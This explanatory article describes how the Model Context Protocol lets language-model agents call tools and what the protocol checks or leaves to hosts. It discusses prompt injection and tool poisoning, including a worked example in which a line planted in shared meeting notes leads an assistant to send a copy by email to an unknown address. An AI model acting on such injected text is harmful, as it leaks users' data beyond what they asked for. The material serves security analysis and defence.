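# Tool-calling protocols, language-model reasoning and injected instructions

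## How does a language model use a tool through a protocol?

A tool-calling protocol is a set of message formats that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses to get other software to do things. A model only produces text. It can draft an email, but another program has to send it, and the protocol specifies the format of the request and the reply. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Security researchers study MCP because strangers may have written some of the text that a model reads before it makes a request.

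### Next-token prediction and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred runs. Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the model does not understand a prompt the way a person does, and simply predicts a likely continuation.

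The model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. This can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier parts of the conversation, documents, and the output of other programs. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. The maximum length of that sequence, called the context window, covers both the model's input and its output.

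An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program sends the context to the model, which outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no further request.

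A single user turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each round adds to the text of the rounds before it. In round forty, the model therefore still reads a file that the agent opened in round two, unless the program has shortened the record. Codex does this by replacing the conversation with a condensed version when the context grows past a set size.

The program carries out the action, not the model. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to call them and with what values. The developer's own code usually runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, though Anthropic's servers do this for a few tools, such as web search.

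A language model learns to write well-formed requests largely through training. Anthropic has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with a handful of common tools, such as a command line and a text editor, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. With an unfamiliar tool, the model has to rely on the description. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, distinguish a tool's code from its description and point out that the model sees only the description. The model therefore cannot check the description against the code.

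### MCP's origin and parts

Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an assistant with a data source, such as a company's file store. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it in November 2024 as an open standard to replace these separate connectors. It launched with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, listed the payments company Block among the early adopters.

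Competitors adopted MCP within about a year. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic had set up with Block and OpenAI under the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, there were then more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and the Python and TypeScript kits for building with MCP had over 97 million downloads a month. When the protocol's maintainers published a major revision in July 2026, they put the figure at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The two counts cover slightly different kits, and automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the numbers are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP.

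The protocol divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application that runs the model and that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. A server offers tools and may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. A client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to exactly one server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor, which creates one client when it connects to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it then connects to a server for local files.

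This layout keeps servers apart. Under the Model Context Protocol design principles, the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. But the host places tool descriptions and results from every connected server in the same model context, so text from one server can affect the calls the model makes to another, even though the servers never exchange messages.

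### One request from start to finish

Suppose an assistant is connected to two servers. The notes server can fetch the user's notes, and the mail server can send email from the user's account. The user asks the assistant to send the notes from Monday's budget meeting to a colleague, Maya, at maya@example.com.

Before the model can do anything with this, the host has to find out what tools exist. Through its two clients it sends each server a request for a list, and each server replies with its tool descriptions. The notes server offers `read_note`, which takes the title of a note. The mail server offers `send_email`. In the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the official specification for this part of the protocol, and with optional fields left out, the description of the mail tool might look like this:

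```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The last part, the input schema, is machine-readable, so a program can check a call against it and reject one that has no recipient. The "description" line is ordinary English, and the mail server's developer can write anything there.

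The host then puts both descriptions into the context along with the user's request. Bolin shows such a list from Codex, in which a weather tool from an MCP server appears in nearly the same form as the agent's built-in command-line tool. The weather tool's name suggests that it gets a forecast, but its description is of a tool that gets weather alerts for a US state, and its inputs are a latitude and a longitude. The entry is still well-formed, but a model would have to guess which of the three is accurate.

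With the tools and the request in its context, the model writes its first tool call, for `read_note` with the title of Monday's meeting. The host recognizes the output as a call, works out which server offers that tool and passes the call on. The notes server returns the text of the notes, and the host adds it to the context. Now the model runs again, on a longer text than before, and writes a second call:

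```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "maya@example.com",
      "subject": "Notes from Monday's budget meeting",
      "body": "Hi Maya, here are the notes from Monday. ..."
    }
  }
}
```

The model writes only the tool's name and the arguments, in whatever format its maker uses. The host wraps these in the protocol's message and adds an identifying number, the protocol version and some details about the client. At this point the host may also show the call to the user and wait for approval. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

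The mail server sends the email and returns a short confirmation, which the host again adds to the context. The model runs a third time and tells the user that the notes are on their way. Since this output contains no tool call, the loop stops.

If the mail server had refused the message, perhaps because of a typo in the address, the result would have explained the error. The specification recommends that clients pass such explanations to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. Tool results are supposed to influence what the model does next, and an agent that ignored them entirely would be useless. This makes it hard to separate the influence a result should have from the influence it should not.

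It also matters how many people contributed to the text. When the model writes the `send_email` call, its context contains instructions from the host's developer, descriptions from the developers of two servers, notes that half a dozen people at the meeting may have edited, and one sentence from the user, the only one of these people who asked for anything to be sent.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside party that gets a model to do what its user or developer did not ask for. The name dates from 2022, when people worried mostly about users typing such text into an application, for example to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. In this form, called direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and the developer is usually the one who loses control.

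In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when text in a model's context comes from someone other than the user. In what they called indirect prompt injection, the attacker never opens the application, but leaves text in a web page, email or document that the application is likely to retrieve later. A user's ordinary request then brings that text into the context. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. These demonstrations are too old to show how today's models would behave, but the distinction between direct and indirect injection is still used. The future cases they considered included an assistant that can both read and send a person's email.

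In the example, the indirect kind could come through the notes. Suppose someone from outside the company attended the budget meeting and added text aimed at the assistant to the shared notes. The assistant fetches the notes, sends them to Maya as the user asked, and then sends a second copy to an address the user has never seen. Both emails go out through valid `send_email` calls with a recipient, a subject and a body. An attacker who controls a server can instead put the text in a tool's description, which researchers call tool poisoning.

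If the model emailed the wrong person because it confused two colleagues named Maya, that would be a plain error rather than the result of an injected instruction, since no outside text caused it. Meeting notes are also full of harmless imperatives. A line such as "Send the revised figures to finance by Friday" is grammatically an instruction, but whether the assistant should act on it depends on what the user wanted.

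Researchers measure the problem with the attack success rate, the share of scored test cases in which the agent did what the injected text called for:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{scored cases in which the agent did what the injected text called for}}{\text{all scored cases}}$$

A typical test case combines a user's task, a set of tools and injected text with a specific goal, such as getting the agent to send an email to a particular address. The researchers run the agent and check whether it sent the email there. If it did in 8 of 100 scored cases, the attack success rate is 8 percent. That rate applies only to the model, tools and injected texts tested, and different attacks on the same agent can give a very different rate. It also doesn't measure whether the agent completed the user's task. An agent that emails both the intended recipient and the attacker's address fails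 the security test, even if the user notices nothing wrong.

An attack with a low success rate can still be a serious risk, because an attacker may get more than one try. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists a text once will often resist it again.

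The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", and MCP does not dictate how an application uses its model. The protocol sets the form of every message between host and server, but the model decides which message to send after reading free text, some of it from strangers.

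## What does the protocol check, and what does it leave to the model?

The mail server receives a `send_email` call as one short message, without the conversation that led to it. Software can check a good deal about that message, but not whether the user wanted the email, because the message contains no evidence of that.

### What fixed rules can settle

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older standard for requests between programs. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to name a method, such as `tools/call`, and to have an identifier different from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. Each request must also give the protocol version and which optional features the client supports, and the server must reject a request that lacks either.

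The server next checks the tool's name. If the model writes `send_mail` and the server only offers `send_email`, the server returns an "unknown tool" error. Names must be unique only within one server, so if the notes server and the mail server both offered a tool called `search`, the host would have to distinguish them, for example by adding a prefix to each name.

The server must then validate the arguments against the input schema. The schema for `send_email` accepts any text as a recipient, but a developer could limit `to` to a fixed list of addresses. This would block emails to strangers, but also to new customers, because the developer wrote the list before the conversation began.

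The model can usually retry a tool call that fails an argument check, because the Model Context Protocol specification treats the failure as an error for the model to read and fix. This helps the model correct a malformed date whether it is acting on the user's request or on an injected instruction.

The last item is credentials, which are optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person allow one application to use their account with another. The client sends an access token with every web request. The server must check that the token is still valid and was issued for this server, and it refuses the call if the token's permissions don't cover the operation. A server running on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment instead. In the Agentic AI Foundation's rough division of the work, the service that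 issues tokens establishes who is asking and what they may do, and the MCP server decides whether to accept the token and whether its own policy allows the call. In the example, a valid token shows that the assistant may send mail from the user's account.

Clients and servers can also state their names and software versions. The protocol does not verify these, and developers are not supposed to base security decisions on them.

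A tool can also declare a format for its results, and the client should check each result against it. For a weather tool, the format might allow a temperature, a humidity and a line of text about conditions. For `read_note`, it would have to allow any text, since people write all sorts of things in notes.

### What a call does not carry

Under the Model Context Protocol schema, a `tools/call` request can contain only the tool's name, its arguments, metadata, and two fields for resuming a call that the server paused to ask for more information. No field holds the user's request or the text that the model had read, and none records whether a person approved the call. A host could add this information to the metadata, which allows extra entries, but there is no standard entry for it. The closest are optional tracing identifiers, which help an operator find a request's log records.

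According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 revision removed sessions and the opening exchange in which client and server identified themselves, so each request now contains everything a server needs to process it. The Model Context Protocol release post says the maintainers wanted any copy of a server to be able to answer any request. Processing a request here means only carrying it out. To send an email, for example, a mail server needs a recipient, a subject and a body, but not the reason for sending it.

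A call also doesn't identify which version of the description the model read. Tool definitions have no version field, and the host may be working from an old copy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a server specifies how long a client can reuse its tool list before requesting it again, with five minutes given in the worked example. This time is only a hint, and the server may change its tools sooner. The server can notify subscribed clients of a change, but a client may already have sent a call based on the old list. If the arguments still fit the new schema, the call passes validation.

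One proposal would have servers publish a digest for each tool, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that a client could detect any change. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from an independent project that had already built something similar. The July revision did not include it, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers have since listed only minor changes, none of which adds it.

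### The same call from two conversations

In the first of two runs of the notes-and-mail assistant, the user asks it to send the notes from Monday's budget meeting to Maya and gives her address. The assistant fetches the notes and writes the email.

In the second run, the user asks only for a summary of the meeting. Someone has added a line to the notes asking for a copy to go to Maya at the same address. The assistant fetches the notes, acts on that line and writes the email. In both runs the mail server could receive exactly this:

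```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    },
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "maya@example.com",
      "subject": "Notes from Monday's budget meeting",
      "body": "Hi Maya, here are the notes from Monday. ..."
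    }
  }
}
```

The two messages are the same byte for byte. The access token is the same too, since both calls use the user's own mail account. Now consider any check $f$ that looks only at the message and always gives the same answer for the same input. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, then

$$m_1 = m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(m_1) = f(m_2),$$

so the check has to allow both emails or stop both. A cleverer check doesn't get around this. Even a second language model would have nothing to go on if it saw only the call. Nor does it matter that Maya is a colleague, since users sometimes give an assistant an address that it has never seen before.

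The line in the notes might not be an attack; a colleague may have promised Maya a copy. Suppose, in a third run, the user asks the assistant to take care of the follow-ups listed in Monday's notes. The assistant reads the same line and writes the same call, but this time the user wanted the email sent. Some defences keep a record, outside the model, of where the address came from. That record would distinguish the first run from the second, but not the second from the third, because in both of those the address comes from the same line of the same note. To tell them apart, the checker also needs information about what the user delegated to the assistant.

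The host is better placed than the server to check a call because it holds the conversation. It can also show the call to the user, and a user who asked for a summary would probably be surprised to see an email to Maya waiting for approval. The check works in that case because the user remembers the request, which is information from outside the message.

### Valid calls that change meaning

Even when the user has approved exactly the right call, the same bytes can turn out to do something else. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, give an example from GitHub's MCP server, which offers a tool for creating a repository, a place to keep a project's code. A call can consist of nothing but the new repository's name:

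```json
{ "name": "create_repository", "arguments": { "name": "project-x" } }
```

The tool has an optional field called `private`. If a call omits the field, version 1.4 of the server creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A model that has read the 1.4 description can correctly omit the field when the user wants the code kept private. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 before the call runs, the code becomes public. Kim and Kang sent the same call to both official releases and recorded the resulting requests on their own machines, so the test created no real repositories. Both versions behaved as described. When the call included `private: true`, the result was private on both.

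They call this failure schema-epoch drift. A schema epoch is the combination of a tool's description, its implementation and any settings that affect security. Drift happens when the model writes a call in one epoch and the call runs in another, where the same bytes have a different security effect. The gap can be long if the call waits for a person's approval, or if the connection drops and the host has to retry.

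Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud also changed between releases. One test release leaves public network access off by default for a new database, while the previous release turns it on. Two other servers changed their behaviour without any change to the relevant description. An older release of one of them, DBHub, let a call alter a database in a supposedly read-only mode, and a later release refused the same call. Comparing the descriptions would not have caught that change.

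To see whether drift could get through a complete commercial system, Kim and Kang ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with an invented tool. The tool had an optional recipient with a safe default given in its description, and the model left the recipient out. While the call waited for permission, the researchers switched the default to a destination the original call had not covered, and the server sent a notice that its tool list had changed. Codex kept the call as written, and all 12 held calls went to the new default. In six control runs, where the tool stayed the same or changed in a compatible way, the call kept its original effect. In two runs with stricter checking, the call stopped before doing anything.

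The failure occurred twelve times out of twelve, but the researchers had timed the update to fall during the wait. The result shows that the failure can pass through a real model and a real host, but not how often it happens by accident. Their deployment tests come closer to everyday conditions. They put two copies of each GitHub version behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests across several copies of a server, and let it pick a copy at random. Whenever a call based on the 1.4 description reached a 1.3 copy, the result was a request for a public repository. An operator who upgrades a few copies at a time will have the same mix of versions for a while, and since July the protocol has expressly allowed any request to go to any copy.

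This is a deployment fault rather than an injection, since nobody planted any text and the model understood the description correctly. Someone who controlled the rollout could cause the failure on purpose, but an ordinary update is enough. As with the two emails, most of the call's meaning lies outside the call. The user cared whether the code would be private, but the call to create `project-x` doesn't specify that. A default on the server determined it, and the model knew of that default only from a description that the call does not identify.

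One easy precaution is to have the model write out every field. This works for GitHub's server but is less useful with the older Azure release, which ignored the network access option and always left access on. When Kim and Kang told the model to do this, its calls contained safe, explicit values, but nine of the 16 that completed still ran on a different release from the one whose description the model had seen.

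### Tying a call to the version the model read

The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, adds the missing version information. The host keeps the exact description that the model read, along with a signed credential that links that description to one release and configuration of the server. When the model writes a call, the host attaches the credential to the call's metadata, where the model cannot see or change it. A gateway program between the host and the copies of the server checks the credential and sends the call to the matching release.

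That release may have gone by the time the call is due to run. The host can allow for this by naming one successor, but only at the moment when the model writes the call. The gateway may use the successor once the original has fully retired, and only if this particular call would stay within what the host had approved. For an implementation $e$ and a call $i$, the condition is

$$\text{actual effects}(e, i) \;\subseteq\; S(e, i) \;\subseteq\; C_i,$$

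where $C_i$ is the set of effects approved for the call and $S(e,i)$ is a deliberately broad estimate of what $e$ might do with it. For `project-x`, $C_i$ covers creating one repository that is no more visible than private. The estimate for version 1.3 with the `private` field left out includes a public repository, so the call may not run there. The estimate for the same version with `private: true` stays inside $C_i$.

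Software can verify the second inclusion, but the first depends on people studying the server's code and writing a profile that misses nothing important. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four servers and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked unchanged on 29 of them. In the other three, the code was rearranged enough to need a human reviewer.

The researchers then compared four policies in a test whose plan they had fixed in advance. The test used two calls that the model had written and the host had approved under GitHub's version 1.4. One call set `private: true`, and the other omitted the field. Version 1.4 was then retired, leaving only 1.3. The researchers repeated each call three times under each policy.

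| Policy after version 1.4 retires | Completed with `private: true` | Completed with the field left out | Public results | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the exact original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Block every call to the other release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow every call to the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

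The first two policies are safe, but they discard approved work that would have done no harm. Only the last policy distinguished the two calls. The demonstration is small, with one tool and one pair of versions, and the three repetitions add little because the software does much the same thing each time. The outcome also follows fairly directly from the design, provided the profile of version 1.3 is right, so the test mainly shows that the pieces work together on GitHub's unmodified server.

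Besides requiring someone to write profiles, the scheme slows calls. It added less than a millisecond per call on a single machine and about 10 milliseconds to a typical call in a version spread over three cloud machines. With 32 requests running at once, the three-machine version completed about 63 percent as many requests per second as a comparable setup without the scheme. Calls also stop if the shared register of releases goes down.

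Formation-consistent dispatch would deliver both emails to Maya. In each run, the model has read the mail server's current description and the call goes to the release it describes, so every credential matches. The credential identifies the description behind the call but not the source of the address, which in the second run was a line in the notes. Kim and Kang leave resistance to prompt injection to separate policies.

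## What does the protocol's trust model assume?

A trust model is the set of assumptions a system makes about which parties and content it can rely on. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly assumes that the host will make the judgements that can't be made from the messages alone. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, obtaining the user's consent and controlling which servers may connect. Whoever builds the host therefore decides which servers' text the model reads together.

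### Duties of hosts, clients and servers

When capitalized in the specification, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. The words have no special force in lower case.

The apparently strictest rule in the Model Context Protocol overview, that hosts must get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, uses a lower-case "must" and so is not a formal requirement. The same page states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The closest rule in capitals is a recommendation that a person should always be able to refuse a call. An application that sends email without asking the user can therefore still conform to the specification.

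| Duty | Whose duty | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | Required |
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitize outputs | Server | Required |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Application | Recommended |
| Make clear which tools the model can use, and when it uses one | Application | Recommended |
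| Show the arguments to the user before sending a call | Client | Recommended |
| Validate results before the model reads them | Client | Recommended |
| Get explicit consent before any tool call | Host | Stated as a principle, in lower case |
| Choose how users and models reach the tools | Application | Left open |

The server is responsible for sanitizing its outputs, but a hostile server won't do it. An honest notes server could strip out broken formatting, but it would struggle to remove the line that an outsider added to Monday's notes, because it would have to identify which sentences in a user's own notes are instructions to an assistant.

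The client's one binding duty in the table depends on whether a server is trusted, and the Model Context Protocol page on tools gives no test for that. The duty also covers only annotations, which are optional labels on a tool. The tool's ordinary English description falls under a lower-case "should" in the overview. A client can ignore an annotation with little loss, but it can't withhold the description from the model, which needs it to choose a tool.

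### Tool annotations

Annotations entered the specification in March 2025. Besides a display title, there are four, each with a yes-or-no value. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers matched each of the four to a decision a client could base on it.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
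| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | true | Check the result for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers don't annotate their tools, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

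Even when developers label tools honestly, the labels can leave out what the user cares about. Sending an email deletes nothing, so the developer of `send_email` could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, although nobody can take the email back. The developer of an internal company notes server could likewise set `openWorldHint` to false because the tool never leaves the company's systems, but the notes can still contain a line from a visitor. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean different things in different deployments, and advise treating whatever counts as external for a tool as possibly untrusted.

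The maintainers were already worried about dishonest labels when they first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the maintainers called all the annotations hints, required clients to distrust them by default and left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

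Hosmer's rule is safe but discards some useful information. If an untrusted server falsely labels a tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary warning. If it falsely labels a tool read-only, the client may skip a confirmation and the user may lose files. A client could therefore accept labels that make it more careful and ignore those that make it less careful. It still couldn't treat a missing warning as evidence that a tool is safe, because a hostile server would omit the warning.

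According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed and make no finer distinction. A user who installs a mail server to send mail is treated as having vouched for all its annotations, probably without having seen any. A company running its own servers behind a login has better reason to trust them than someone who found one on the internet, but few clients take this into account. No client lets users filter tools by annotation, and none shows the annotations when it asks for approval. The closest feature in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of its users have turned on.

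Installation also happens only once, but a server can change at any time. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance for organizations that adopt the protocol, warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. The user may never learn of the change, whether it is malicious or an ordinary improvement. The guidance, written in May, covers the November 2025 version of the specification, but the changelog for the July revision adds no requirement to ask the user again.

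### Proposals for more annotations

When the maintainers published their post, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open:

- Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, which GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote together after running into gaps in their own MCP systems
- Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX
- `unsafeOutputHint`
- `secretHint`
- `trustedHint`

The July changelog lists no new tool annotations, so that revision included none of the five. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering them together, since a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use. A tool that searches email is much riskier when the agent also has one that can send text to strangers. This combination is central to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

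The group is also discussing whether servers should be able to annotate individual results as well as tools. The notes server could then flag a particular note that someone outside the company had edited, whereas an annotation on `read_note` has to cover every note in the company.

The maintainers sort such proposals into hints and contracts. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If a label has to be true to be useful, it is a contract, and another part of the system has to enforce it. For example, a company may need to be certain that a tool cannot send its files elsewhere. A label saying so would be useless if the server were dishonest, but a network rule that blocks outgoing connections would still work.

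Annotations also don't help the model resist injected text. They can only help the host react, for example by requiring approval for every email once the model has read outside content. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as an obstacle and prefer to run tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage, while companies mostly want additional annotations.

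### Why the protocol leaves so much open

Much of this looseness is deliberate. One of the principles on the architecture page is that servers should be extremely easy to build and easy to combine. The host handles the complicated work so that each server can stay small. The maintainers also kept annotations optional to make servers easy to write.

The maintainers also judge proposed additions against the Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles*. One principle is that they should be slow to add features, because removing one from such a widely used protocol is nearly impossible. Another is that they should not add permanent structure to make up for model weaknesses that are probably temporary, because models improve faster than protocols.

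That second principle is sensible for a model that writes malformed dates. Whether it applies to prompt injection depends on whether models' vulnerability to it is temporary. If future models reliably ignore instructions in meeting notes, a standard record of who wrote each line will be less necessary. Otherwise, every host that wants such a record will have to devise its own until a standard exists.

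There is also a security argument for openness. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Clare Liguori of Amazon's cloud division valued the protocol as a control point, a single place where a company can see that an agent is acting and restrict what it does. Companies have no such place when an agent types commands directly into a computer. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft added that no one protocol would solve every security problem, and the panel expected companies to surround MCP with gateways, policy systems and identity checks. The July revision makes this a little easier by requiring calls sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block `send_email` without opening the message.

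The NSA accepts that MCP is useful but judges that people have adopted it faster than its security model has developed. It compares MCP to early web protocols, which also gave developers a lot of freedom and little guidance on safe use. Both the NSA and MCP's maintainers expect the real controls to sit outside the protocol, but the NSA objects that many people deploying MCP have not built them.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

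The revision restricts when a server can ask the user for something. Previously, a server could send its own requests to the client over a connection that stayed open. Now, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, it must reply to a call by stating what further information it needs, and the client sends the call again with the answer. The release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) adds that a server may ask only while handling a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended but did not require.

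A mail server can therefore still ask the user to confirm a long list of recipients during a `send_email` call, but it can't open a dialog unprompted. This partly addresses an NSA complaint about servers that query their clients. However, the rule guarantees only that the user or the agent started the exchange, and a line in the notes can lead the agent to start one.

Removing sessions moved some information into the model's context. A shopping server that used to remember a basket during a session now returns an identifier for the basket, called a handle, and the model copies it into later calls. The maintainers consider this an improvement because the model can see the handle and use it across several tools. Nik Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, describes a new risk in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026). A handle is just a string in the conversation,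 so injected text may be able to supply or expose one.

The specification recommends, but does not require, precautions for server developers that address part of this risk. Where users log in, the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket, so a stolen handle is useless to anyone else. This check doesn't help if injected text causes the user's own agent to misuse the basket, because the agent has permission to use it. Where there is no login, the handle is the only proof of access, so the server should make it hard to guess and let it expire.

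Kale argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers, which fairly describes the work they now face but overstates what the protocol did before. The NSA had already noted that MCP did not define how to tie a session to a person's identity, so any developers who relied on sessions for security had to build that link themselves.

The revision also tightened authorization. An assistant may connect to many servers that use different login services, and an attacker can try to make the client confuse one service with another. When a login reply names the service that issued it, the client must now check that name against its own record. The changelog only recommends that login services include the name, though the release-candidate post says a future version will require clients to reject replies without it. Clients must also keep credentials from each login service separate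 and never use them with another.

The maintainers count six authorization changes, of which the changelog lists three. The third listed change requires clients to state what kind of application they are, which mainly prevents failed logins. The three unlisted changes clarify how to renew access, how permissions add up when a client asks for more, and where to find a login service's details. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents the changes as established practice in identity systems applied to MCP, and sees their value in making explicit which service vouches for which client and credential.

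### A verified server can still return a stranger's text

Suppose the notes server passes all these checks. The login service is the right one, the token is valid, and a well-known company runs the server. The assistant asks for Monday's notes and receives them exactly as stored, including the visitor's line, which the company delivered but did not write. Similarly, a web browser's secure connection to an email provider shows that the page comes from the provider, but doesn't show whether the emails in the inbox are honest.

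Google's Chrome team drew the same distinction in June 2026 in its warning about WebMCP, a separate, experimental interface through which a website can offer tools to an agent in the browser. With these tools, the agent doesn't have to guess what each button does. Websites can sign up to test WebMCP from Chrome version 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The security guidance describes two ways for malicious instructions to reach the agent (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A website can put them in its own tool definitions. An otherwise trustworthy site can also return them in someone else's text, such as a user's comment, and checking the site's identity doesn't prevent this.

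The Chrome team also considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model, because a model's output is probabilistic. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, it is a reason not to design the protocol as if prompt injection were a temporary weakness.

WebMCP already has some of the labels that MCP's maintainers are still debating. In guidance updated in September, Chrome for Developers (2026) advises websites to use `untrustedContentHint` for tools that return users' posts or outside data, and `consequentialHint` for important or irreversible actions. `consequentialHint` would cover sending an email better than MCP's `destructiveHint` does.

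Chrome's guidance on read-only tools, however, is looser than MCP's rule. Under MCP, a client may rely on a label such as `readOnlyHint` only if it trusts the server. Chrome's advice on confirmations omits this condition. It says agent developers should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. The same guidance warns that a website's tool definitions may be hostile.

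### How often descriptions and code disagree

A server's owner can also describe its own tools inaccurately. A digital signature could show who wrote a description and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the description was accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions are inaccurate. They compared each tool's description, including its name and input format, with its code in 2,214 Python servers from several public marketplaces.

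They count a tool as inconsistent if

$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}),$$

where $\Phi$ stands for what the tool does and $\Psi$ for its side effects, first as described and then as implemented. The described function has to match the real one in both directions, so a tool fails if it does more or less than its description promises. For side effects, the description only has to mention everything that happens.

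| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tools, among all tools | 1,907 of 19,200 | 9.93% |
| Inconsistent tools, among those with a description | 1,907 of 17,030 | 11.20% |
| Tools with no description at all | 2,170 of 19,200 | 11.30% |
| Servers with at least one inconsistent tool | 775 of 2,214 | 35.00% |

Most of these inconsistencies look like carelessness. The most common fault, found in 35.4 percent of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Undeclared side effects accounted for another 24.8 percent. Just 183 servers, about 8 percent of the total, contained 60 percent of the inconsistent tools.

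Shi and colleagues had 17,030 programs to check, too many to read by hand, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. A separate program first collected the code behind each tool, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep. The model then answered two questions, whether the tool's description and code were consistent and whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, a third query decided. On a sample that people had labelled, the model caught only 47 percent of the inconsistent tools when asked just the first question. When asked just the second, it caught all of them but raised many false alarms.

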